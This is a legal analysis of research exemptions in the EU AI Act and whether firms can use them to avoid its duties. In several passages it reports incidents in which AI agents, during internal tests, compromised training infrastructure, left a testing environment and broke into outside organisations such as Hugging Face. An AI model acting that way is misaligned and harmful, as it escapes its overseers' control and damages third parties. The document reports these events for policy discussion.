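# Research exemptions in AI legislation and whether they become commercial loopholes

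## What a research exemption is and how it can be misused

A research exemption frees research from some or all of a law's duties. Data protection, chemicals and patent law all have such exemptions, and so do many newer AI laws. Legislators write them because a law made for finished products is a poor fit for research, whose outcome is not yet known. But companies do research too, mostly to develop something they can sell, and an exemption that helps a university laboratory may also shelter a business.

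A recent case shows how hard it can be to separate research from commercial use. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers an unreleased model that the AI company calls "Model 2". In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates in its "standard R&D process" (research and development) and does not intend to release. Yet the report also says that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, for generating data and for agentic work (tasks of many steps that a model carries out largely by itself). According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company rated it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks on Claude Mythos 5, its best model until then.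 Model 2 thus began as an experiment and became a working tool without going on sale. Anthropic's statement to Axios was not a legal claim to any exemption, but under a law that exempts research, someone would have to decide whether a model used this way counts as research, and for how long.

That decision may matter most under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI outright, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems (including many used in education) and puts none on minimal-risk systems. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and are stricter for those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it into use under their own name. They usually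 apply once the provider does one of two things. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, whether for money or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a user or for the provider's own use. Because the second covers the provider's own use, a company cannot simply assume that a tool it keeps to itself is outside the law. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats whether the Act covers models used only internally as an open question.

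### Purpose tests and stage tests

Research exemptions come in two main forms, and the AI Act has one of each.

A purpose test exempts a system based on why somebody builds and uses it. Article 2(6) of the Act, for example, excludes systems and models made and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A stage test exempts any work, commercial or not, until a set event, which under Article 2(8) is the placing on the market or putting into service.

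Suppose a linguistics department trains a small model to study how children learn grammar, and its researchers use it for ten years. A purpose test can exempt all ten years of that work. Suppose instead that a software firm is building a tool that ranks job applicants. Its motive is wholly commercial, so a purpose test does not exempt it. But a stage test exempts its development work until the first customer starts using the tool, when the full duties apply.

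The two forms can be misused in different ways. Under a purpose test, an authority has to judge a company's motive, mostly from paperwork the company wrote. A release is much easier to observe than a motive, but the company chooses whether and when to release.

Legislators describe both forms in recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, which the website AI Act Explorer reproduces. They write that the Act should not apply to "product-oriented research" before release. A company that develops a product under the stage test is therefore doing what the legislators meant to allow, and its profit motive is not evidence of abuse.

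Exemptions also differ in how much they remove. Both exemptions in the AI Act are full: the Act's ordinary duties do not apply while the exemption holds, though the stage test does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mostly has partial exemptions. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, lists them in the consultation version of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). A research organisation may keep personal data for longer, may reuse data collected for another purpose without the usual compatibility check, and may refuse a request to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data and must adopt safeguards. An unjustified claim to a partial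 exemption therefore leaves most of the law in place, whereas an unjustified claim to a full exemption can remove the records an authority would have used to notice the problem.

### Why legislators exempt research

In recital 25 the legislators wrote that the Act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. These reasons usually come with an argument based on risk.

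Freedom of science has the firmest legal basis. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint. The EDPB treats the GDPR's research rules as a balance between that freedom and the right to data protection, which the Charter also guarantees. Under the GDPR's recitals, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, so companies can invoke the freedom too.

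The argument from risk is that a system in a laboratory can hurt fewer people than one on the market. Pistillo suggests something like this when he compares the AI Act with EU chemicals law: if researchers work under properly controlled conditions, an accident will probably stay contained. This seems right for most research, but it is weaker for the strongest AI models, whose developers run them with access to code, networks and other tools. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had disclosed in June 2026 that three of its models, one of them unreleased, carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in July it temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that AI agents had compromised it. None of this required a product to be on sale. The argument from risk depends on the controls around a system, but a stage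 test checks only whether the system has been released.

The third reason is competitiveness, which is the most openly commercial. The EU treaties aim to strengthen the Union's scientific and technological bases and encourage it to become more competitive. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. That could be enough to stop a small firm from working on an untested idea.

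The opposite complaint is that the exemptions protect too little. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a position paper addressed to AI scientists, uses everyday research examples to argue that the Act's duties could apply to research in many more cases than the field is aware of, and that the required documentation could become an obstacle to science. If that is right, narrowing an exemption to catch companies would also burden academic researchers.

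### Why the word "research" does not settle the matter

The most widely used definition of research comes from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote so that governments could measure spending on research and development (R&D) consistently. The manual defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", including work to devise new applications of existing knowledge.

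An activity has to meet five criteria:

- It is novel. In a business, the findings must be new to the firm and not already in use in its industry, which rules out copying and reverse engineering.
- It is creative, in that it rests on original ideas. Routine changes to a product do not count.
- It is uncertain. At the outset nobody can fix the result, the cost or the time precisely.
- It is systematic, with a plan, a budget and records.
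- It is transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers could use the results.

A business can meet the last criterion without making its results public. The OECD accepts that businesses will protect their results by secrecy or intellectual property, and expects them only to record the results for their own researchers.

The OECD manual then divides R&D into three types and gives a computing example of each. Basic research seeks knowledge without any particular application in view, for example by studying the general properties of algorithms that handle large amounts of real-time data. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim, for example by studying how spammers operate to find ways to reduce spam. Experimental development draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new products or processes or improve old ones. The manual's example is a start-up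 that takes researchers' code and develops the business case for an online marketing product.

That last example is R&D, even though it is about as commercial as work can be. The OECD does warn against confusing experimental development with "product development", the whole path from idea to market, of which experimental development is only one possible stage. That stage ends when the five criteria stop applying. A prototype that tests whether a risky technique works at all is R&D, while a pre-production unit that a firm builds to obtain a certificate is not. The manual therefore separates research from routine work but does not try to separate science from commerce, since statisticians counting a country's research spending want to include companies.

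Training Model 2 would very likely pass all five criteria, since the outcome is uncertain and the aim is to find out something new. Staff who then use it to write ordinary software are mostly doing routine work, which the OECD excludes unless it is part of a project to develop new methods. Inside an AI company, research and routine work are hard to separate. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Its researchers test many ideas and build the successful ones into a core training run, so an afternoon's coding might belong to an experiment, the next commercial model or both.

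The AI Act's drafters saw this difficulty and so distinguished "product-oriented research" from scientific research. But as Pistillo points out, the Act defines neither term. Data protection law offers no ready substitute, since the EDPB acknowledges that there is no universally agreed definition of scientific research.

### When an exemption becomes a loophole

Not every commercial use of a research exemption is a loophole, though people often use the term that broadly. Yew and colleagues, who study how firms might get around the AI Act, offer a stricter standard. They borrow the term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and apply it only to practices that comply with the letter of the law, run contrary to its intent, and are economically rational, for instance because they cost less than compliance.

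The first condition excludes more than one might expect. A company that claims a system serves science alone while selling it to customers has broken the law rather than found a loophole under Article 2(6), and the remedy is inspection and fines. Fixing a true loophole requires a change in the rule or in how the authorities read it.

The condition about intent causes the most argument, because the AI Act's legislators wanted both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Yew and colleagues add competition and openness to these aims, and count it as misuse when a firm takes the exemption but publishes nothing, or uses research jobs to keep talented people away from its rivals. Their case on openness is weaker because, as they concede, the Act does not tie the exemption to open results. A company that exposes the public to an untested system in the name of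 research defeats the aim of protecting health and safety, while one that trains a model in secret and never uses it on anybody hardly does.

The costs estimated above would matter to a start-up but are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The largest developers would more plausibly want to avoid delay, disclosure and outside scrutiny than to save money. They also have reason to stay within the letter of the law, because fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

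Yew and colleagues acknowledge that their account consists mostly of hypotheses. The Act is new, they found little documentation of firms avoiding it in practice, and they rely on precedents from other fields. Four routes to avoidance recur in those fields and in AI.

A firm can relabel product work by describing ordinary commercial development as scientific research to pass a purpose test, without changing the work itself. The EU AI Act leaves some room for this because Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial R&D, as Yew and colleagues note.

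Under a stage test, a firm can prolong its exemption by putting off the event that would end the research phase. Some delay is normal and even desirable, because companies use the time for safety testing. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before its release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. But a model can give its developer a commercial advantage without being released. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" from the time before it was generally available, and said it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months, in a post reproduced by the newsletter *Living One Model Ahead* (2026). A release may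 also never come. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported fears among staff at both companies that some internal models are too dangerous to release at all. Under a pure stage test, the models that worry their makers most could stay exempt longest. How far the AI Act has this flaw depends on whether internal use counts as putting into service.

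*Passing results to a company.* One organisation does the research under an exemption, and a different organisation, or another department of the same firm, turns the results into a product. Yew and colleagues describe how research-only datasets end up in commercial use, sometimes on purpose, which is known as "data laundering", and sometimes by accident, because large organisations lose track of where their data came from. They also raise the possibility of wilful blindness, where a firm moves work into its research arm knowing that some of the output will probably end up in products. Each step may be lawful on its own, which makes it hard to say who should have complied, and when.

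*Using the system while calling it a study.* Unlike the other routes, which concern how a system is developed, this one concerns what it does to people. A provider could use a high-risk or even a prohibited system on the public and call it an "in-the-wild" experiment, a danger that Yew and colleagues take up from earlier critics of the Act. Researchers have good reasons to try systems outside the laboratory, and a trial with a protocol, informed participants and an end date differs clearly from a service that happens to collect data. The legislators anticipated part of this problem, writing in recital 25 that the freedom to develop products before release does not affect the Act's separate rules on testing in real-world conditions.

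## The EU AI Act's exemption for systems built only for scientific research

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", if they are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research ...". This sentence largely determines how far a company can avoid the Act by relabelling product work as research, or by running a service and calling it a study.

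### How the exemption entered the Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no research exemption. The Council, which represents member state governments, added one in its negotiating position of December 2022. Its wording was almost the same as today's, and it came with a broader exclusion for any research and development activity on AI systems. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 instead based the exemption on a system's stage of development and included more safeguards. It required researchers to respect fundamental rights, kept real-world testing under the Act, and let the Commission adopt further rules to prevent abuse of the exemption.

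The final text of 2024 includes both kinds of test. The Council's purpose test became Article 2(6), which the negotiators extended to cover models as well as systems. The Parliament's stage test became Article 2(8). This exemption still does not cover real-world testing, but the negotiators dropped the Commission's power to make rules against abuse. They also did not copy the Parliament's safeguards into Article 2(6), so that article does not mention real-world testing.

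### What the words require

In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) interprets "specifically" in Article 2(6) to mean that the developer must have made the system only for research. He reads the provision as also requiring that research be the system's only purpose when it goes into use.

Article 2(6) refers to systems "put into service", so it adds to the stage test once people start using a system, as with the linguists' grammar model. A model that researchers train, take apart and delete hardly needs a purpose test, because the stage test already covers work on a model that nobody has put into service.

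The word "sole" rules out mixed purposes, but it is less clear whose purpose counts. Companies pay for research because they expect to profit from it eventually. If that expectation were a purpose in the sense of Article 2(6), hardly any company laboratory could use the exemption. But the wording concerns what a system is built and deployed for, which is closer to its function than to its owner's finances. Suppose a firm sells software that only counts cells in microscope images, and only laboratories buy it. The software's only function is research, but the firm sells it to make money, and the Act leaves open which of these purposes determines whether the exemption applies. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023, in a paper that Pistillo cites, that any public release probably ends the exemption, because research is then unlikely to be the only purpose. That argument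 is persuasive for a chatbot open to everybody but much less so for the cell counter.

Pistillo interprets "scientific research and development" by starting from recital 25, where the legislators treat "product-oriented research" separately. He concludes that scientific research must not be aimed at a product. To find the boundary, he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which has a similar pair of terms. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot or full-size plant. Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, the scale and purpose of the work.

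He gives two examples of AI research that would meet both. One is the training of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as a hidden objective, to study it. The other is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a model carries out internally. His examples of product-oriented work are training methods that patch weaknesses in current systems and ways to use graphics processors more efficiently.

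Scale seems the weaker criterion, and Pistillo himself has doubts about it. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but clearly scientific. A tonnage limit makes sense for a chemical because the quantity limits how many people it can reach, but Article 2(6) sets no size limit, and a court that read one in would be adding a condition. The other criterion is purpose, which Pistillo admits is hazy on its own, since general knowledge about learning algorithms may end up in the next generation of products.

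The phrase "including their output" in Article 2(6) is probably there because the Act can apply to providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use a system's output. Without it, a research model in Boston might come under the Act because a laboratory in Lyon uses its predictions. If a company trains a product on artificial data from an exempt model, the product is a separate system and would have to meet the conditions of Article 2(6) itself to be exempt. A company would therefore have a weak argument that the phrase permanently exempts whatever such a model produces.

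### Why a recital cannot widen the article

Recital 109, which concerns the duties of providers of general-purpose models, is more generous than Article 2(6). It exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from those duties, while encouraging them to comply voluntarily. Article 2(6) covers only systems and models both "developed and put into service" solely for research. Taken literally, the recital would exempt a researcher who merely uses a commercial model in a study.

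The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson*, a 1998 Swedish case about cattle breeding, that the recitals in an EU law's preamble are not binding and cannot justify departing from its provisions. Pistillo lists later judgments on the same point, the latest from 2026, and concludes that recital 109 cannot override the article. A recital may still help to interpret an unclear provision, so recital 25 can be used to clarify the undefined term "scientific research". Recital 109 cannot be used this way because it contradicts a word that is clear.

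Recital 109 matters more to researchers who modify a general-purpose model than to those who only use one, because a user is not the model's provider and does not have a provider's duties. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, note that on current interpretations fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) may make the researcher a provider, and that the threshold is not precise.

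### Four cases

The two requirements, on development and on use, give four combinations.

| Purpose in development | Purpose in use | Exempt under Article 2(6)? | Settled or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Research | Yes | Settled in the laboratory; disputed for studies in everyday settings |
| Research | Something else | Not for the new use | Settled for the new use; disputed for public release and for the earlier work |
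| Something else | Research | No, on the wording | Disputed, mainly for research systems that contain a commercial model |
| Something else | Something else | No | Settled |

Article 2(6) exempts systems that researchers build and use only for research, but it is less clear whether the exemption still applies when they use a system outside the laboratory. Suppose psychologists build a camera system that reads pupils' emotions and run it in a real classroom for a term. The Act bans emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not apply if the system is exempt under Article 2(6). Bizzaro and Napolitano write that a system loses the research privilege once somebody uses it in a real environment with real data, and recital 25 preserves the Act's rules on real-world testing. But the only binding sentence to that effect is in Article 2(8), and the reservation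 in recital 25 directly follows a discussion of product-oriented research, so it may cover only that kind of research. A rule that real data always ends the exemption would also exclude much ordinary science. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, published on HealthManagement.org, points out that AI research commonly involves controlled deployment with live data. The psychologists would still need to satisfy data protection law, and probably an ethics committee, but the AI Act's ban might well not bind them. This is the widest gap in Article 2(6), and companies can use it too.

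When a research system moves to another use, the Act's duties apply to that use. Under Recital 25, the exclusion does not affect those duties once research leads to a release. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether somebody must then check the model's compliance back to its origin, and call this practically impossible. That seems too strong, since the Act requires documentation from whoever releases the system, not from everybody who worked on it. But a firm that adopts a university's model may find that nobody kept the records it needs, and may have to reconstruct them or retrain the model.

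The third row of the table affects the most researchers. A sociologist who analyses interviews with a commercial transcription program is using a system that its maker did not build for research. Under both Recital 25 and the article, the Act still covers such systems when researchers use them. In practice this often requires nothing of the sociologist, because the maker bears most of the duties and many systems carry none. But a university that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" and has duties of its own.

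The main dispute is about a research team that builds its own system around a commercial model. The model does not qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6), but the system arguably does. Pistillo thinks the words "AI systems or AI models" could mean that either can be exempt separately, though he notes that another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view. If the system lost its exemption because of the model inside it, a great deal of current academic work would come under the Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* likewise warns that the Act's duties extend further into research than scientists assume.

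Article 2(6) does not exempt a system developed and used for a purpose other than scientific research, even if the company also collects data for a paper. The applicant-ranking tool from the first section would not qualify even if its maker published a study of its results every year.

### Company laboratories and joint projects

The exemption in Article 2(6) applies regardless of who does the research. By contrast, one of EU copyright law's exceptions for text and data mining is open only to certain institutions, including research organisations that work on a non-profit basis or in the public interest. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, follows the concept of a research organisation from copyright into AI research.

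A company laboratory can therefore qualify for the exemption, and some of Pistillo's clearest examples come from companies. Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, to learn how brain, body and environment produce behaviour. OpenAI trained small models with most of their internal connections set to zero, so that researchers could trace how the models work. Neither project seems to have been aimed at a product.

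Drug companies are a harder case. Suppose a company builds a model that suggests molecules for testing and uses it only in its own laboratories. Its research is product-oriented in the everyday sense, because it means to sell a drug. But recital 25 refers to product-oriented research on AI systems or models, which suggests that the product in question is the AI system. On that reading, the drug company's model is a scientific instrument and can be exempt. Pistillo raises the related possibility that "scientific research and development" refers to scientific projects in general, not to research on AI. If so, Article 2(6) would mostly cover AI used as a laboratory tool, and the case for exempting models that AI companies use in-house to develop other models would be much weaker.

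Joint projects between universities and companies may not meet Article 2(6)'s requirement that a system's "sole" purpose be scientific research. For example, a university hospital and a device maker might build a model that predicts sepsis, under a contract that gives the company an option to license it. During development, the exemption for work done before a system is put into service covers them, so the model's purpose hardly matters. Once doctors on two wards start using the predictions in a year-long study, the system has been put into service, and only Article 2(6) can keep it outside the Act. The university would say that the study is the model's only use, but an authority might reply that the licence option gave the model a commercial purpose from the start.

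A strict reading favours the authority, but oddly, a publicly funded project could then lose the exemption by meeting the terms of its grant. According to the HealthManagement.org article, such projects may have to engage industry partners as part of their duty to transfer knowledge. A more sensible test would be what the hospital uses the system for during the study, with any later product treated as a new use with full duties. The company would still have the real advantage of clinical evidence from an exempt study, but the Act would apply before the company sold anything.

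Bizzaro and Napolitano argue from cases like this that the Act's exemptions rest on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research and ignore how much AI research is collaborative. Neither article mentions that division, and other critics have the opposite complaint, that commercial research qualifies too easily.

### The loophole argument

The legal scholar Liane Colonna made that complaint in 2023, while the drafts were still under negotiation, in a book chapter titled *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's affairs so that the lightest rules apply.) Yew and colleagues build on it, arguing that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research and development or require anyone to publish, and that a firm can use it to gather talent and patents.

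Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research. Michèle Finck's *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) compares the AI Act with the GDPR. Applying the GDPR's broad notion of research to the AI Act would exempt a great deal of company research. But the comparison is limited because the GDPR has no separate test based on a product's stage of development, so its notion of research has to cover more. The GDPR's research exemptions are also mostly partial, whereas the one in Article 2(6) is full.

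The word "sole" also supplies much of the limit that Colonna, and Yew and colleagues, find missing. Pistillo, citing Finck, writes that using a system for research does not exempt it from the Act; the developer must have built it for scientific research. A company that builds a model both for research and for its next product therefore does not qualify. The remaining loophole is much smaller than an exemption for all commercial R&D. It consists of company research with no product yet in view and cases like the drug model, where lawyers can disagree in good faith about what the product is.

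Critics are right that the exemption's text does not require openness, and the words "sole purpose" do not create such a requirement, because secret research can still be research. Colonna considers it "inequitable" for an entity to invoke the exemption when it will not make its results public. Yew and colleagues add that a firm may withhold research in subtler ways, by publishing without code or documentation, or by publishing work that only its own hardware and engineers can put to use. The best legal support for a duty to publish would be the statement in recital 25 that research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but a recital cannot add or remove a condition. An authority can still use secrecy as evidence. If a laboratory never publishes anything about a model and the sales department keeps asking for it, the claim of a purely scientific purpose looks doubtful.

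The argument about talent and patents is the least convincing. Yew and colleagues describe a firm that attracts top researchers with the promise of free enquiry, patents what they find until rivals abandon the field, and then leaves the exemption and sells the result. This could happen, but the AI Act has little to do with it, because a firm can hire researchers and file patents without any exemption. The firm must comply with the Act by the time it sells anything, so the public loses no protection from unsafe products. Any harm would be to competition, and competition authorities are better placed to deal with that.

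### Evidence of misuse

When Yew and colleagues wrote about misuse of this exemption in 2025, they had to take their examples from whaling and patents. Many disputes about research and testing have since become public, but they concern the stage test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more.

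Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that lawyers consider testing outside the Act's reach because of its research exemption. They argue from Article 2(8) that the models had not yet been placed on the market or put into service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have claimed that it built these models solely for science. The closest thing to a proven breach concerns reporting. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027.

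The lack of cases under Article 2(6) is weak evidence that nobody misuses the exemption. A company that relies on it does not have to notify anyone, so an authority would normally learn of it only through a complaint or an accident, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. Still, there is good reason to expect few cases, because Article 2(8) already exempts a company's product development without requiring the company to prove its purpose. The company gains from Article 2(6) only after it starts using the system, either in-house or on the public in the name of a study, so those are the two uses to check for misuse.

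### Remedies and official guidance

Yew and colleagues propose using technical standards to add criteria that keep the exemptions close to their original aims. This looks like the wrong tool for Article 2(6), because a standard cannot change which systems the Act covers. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but a system exempt under Article 2(6) has no requirements to meet. Clarifying or changing the exemption's scope would take an amendment, a judgment or, less authoritatively, interpretive guidelines from the Commission. Yew and colleagues also caution that exploitable gaps may be inherent in written law and sometimes lead to useful innovation.

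Making publication a condition of the exemption, as Colonna's objection implies, would address secrecy directly. But it would also push researchers to publish dangerous or half-finished findings, and an inventor who publishes before filing generally loses the chance of a European patent, which would hurt universities as well as firms. The HealthManagement.org article makes the milder proposal of requiring more transparency about private partners in research and defining scientific research and real-world conditions more clearly. Disclosing a partner takes little effort and would help in cases like the sepsis model, but not when a company works alone. Bizzaro and Napolitano want detailed guidelines and predictable safe harbours, meaning conditions under which a researcher can be sure of the exemption. These would most help small laboratories without lawyers, but a company could design its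 paperwork to fit the published conditions as easily as a university could.

The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* acknowledges that stakeholders have asked how to apply Article 2(6) and Article 2(8), especially in pre-clinical research and in product development for medicines and medical devices, and promises to make guidance on this a priority. The promise has no legal deadline, because the research exemptions are not on the list of topics for mandatory guidelines reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. Any guidelines would also not bind the courts.

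A definition of scientific research may come first from data protection law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to define the term in the GDPR, with wording that expressly allows research to also further a commercial interest. In *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, Wyber (2026) expects that this definition could become a reference point for other EU laws, because they don't define research in their binding provisions, apart from REACH, which does so only for chemicals. If courts borrowed the GDPR definition for the AI Act, a commercial interest would no longer count against calling a project scientific, and the limits of Article 2(6) would depend almost entirely on the word "sole".

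## The EU AI Act's exemption for work before release

A company developing an AI product rarely needs the scientific exemption, because Article 2(8) already exempts its research, testing and development until release, whatever the motive.

That exemption is temporary, and much of what the provider skipped during development falls due at release. The provider of a high-risk system must then document its design choices, its training data and its work on bias, which is hard to do for the first time in the week before launch. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, note that companies in practice have to plan for compliance while they are still doing research. (Their paper is a later version of *Beware!*, the position paper mentioned above.)

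The exemption ends when a system is placed on the market or put into service. Supplying a system, even for free, counts as placing it on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". A provider's own use counts as putting the system into service only if it is for the system's "intended purpose", as when the firm with the applicant-ranking tool starts sorting its own job applicants with it. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Article 3(63) creates a parallel exemption for general-purpose models by leaving those used for research or prototyping before release out of the definition.

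### Why companies need not claim to do science

The Act is part of the EU's product safety law, which deals with finished products. A toy maker may build as many prototypes as it likes, and the law applies once the toy reaches a shop. Legislators treated product-oriented AI research the same way.

One practical advantage of the exemption, which critics tend to overlook, is that a company gains nothing by presenting a product as scientific research before release. In return for the exemption, the public is supposed to get products that meet every requirement the day they are released.

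Article 2(8) requires exempt work to comply with other EU law, so a company that trains a model on personal data before release still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR. A company cannot regain the exemption for a system after releasing it, so the Act continues to cover a released chatbot while the company experiments on its users.

### The limit: testing in real-world conditions

The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition gives no criteria for "real-world" conditions other than being outside a laboratory or simulation.

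For high-risk systems, Article 60 sets the conditions of such a test. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* and the full text of the Act in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the main ones are these:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
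- The provider registers the test in an EU database. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry, unless the provider agrees to make it public.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
- People who take part give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
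- Qualified staff oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system decides.

Article 60 does not permit tests of practices that the Act bans. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* also requires that participants receive "concise, clear, relevant, and understandable" information before the test starts, so that they know what they are consenting to. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, where asking for it might prevent the test.

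A test that meets the conditions does not count as putting the system into service. The definition requires the provider to fulfil all of them, which suggests that a test without approval or consent may count as a release, with all the duties that follow. Article 2(8) does not exempt field tests of low-risk systems either, but the Act imposes so few duties on these systems that an exemption would remove little.

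The alternative to Article 60 is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a national authority supervises a company's development and testing under an agreed plan, for a limited time and before release. Articles 57 to 59 govern sandboxes, and the plan can include real-world tests. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines. Most of the duties that carry fines begin only at release, so the greater benefit is probably the authority's advice, along with a report that the company can use later as evidence of compliance. Companies in a sandbox remain liable for damage to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports the criticism that this liability could deter developers from joining. It may, but without it the people who take part in the tests would bear the losses from the developer's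 mistakes.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the exemption in Article 2(8), but it changed the rules that apply where the exemption ends.

Article 60 used to cover only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. It now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit road or air tests of AI in vehicles and aircraft, and tests of machinery, if they first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission of it. These frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, but they do not have to require that tests be registered in the EU database or that the system's decisions be reversible. Leaving out reversibility makes sense, since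 an emergency stop cannot be reversed. It is harder to see why member states may waive registration for tests of self-driving lorries when tests of hiring software must be registered.

The amendment also gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to open at least one sandbox each. It lets the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox, mainly for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard.

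### A triage model, from old records to sale

Suppose a university hospital develops a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Annex III lists emergency triage systems, so the model will be high-risk.

*Training on old records.* The hospital trains the model on ten years of past admissions and tests it on records it held back. Article 2(8) clearly exempts this work from the AI Act, and would do so even if the hospital had already registered a company to sell the result. Data protection law still applies to the records.

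The hospital then connects the model to its live admissions system. The model scores each arriving patient, but no doctor or nurse sees the score, and researchers later compare it with what the staff decided. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) warn in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* that this may already be real-world testing, even though no patient's care changes, because the hospital is testing the system for its intended purpose. A run limited to technical checks, such as whether the data arrive in the right format, may stay within the exemption, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary of their paper.

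The wording makes their warning hard to dismiss. The silent run tests whether the model ranks patients as well as nurses do, and it takes place in an emergency department, not a laboratory. But the result would be odd, because the hospital would have to ask patients for consent to a test that cannot affect them, and some of those patients would be unconscious. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption covers this step, and a careful hospital would ask the authority before starting.

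*Piloting on patients.* In a pilot, the nurses see the scores and may act on them, so the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer holds. Article 2(6) might still cover the study, but hoping to sell the model raises the same doubt as the licence option on the sepsis model. If Article 2(6) does not apply, the hospital needs an approved plan, registration and consent under Article 60, or a place in a regulatory sandbox. The pilot may also need separate approval under medical device law. The Act has no consent exception for emergencies, so the pilot would have to leave out patients who cannot give consent, including many of those for whom triage matters most.

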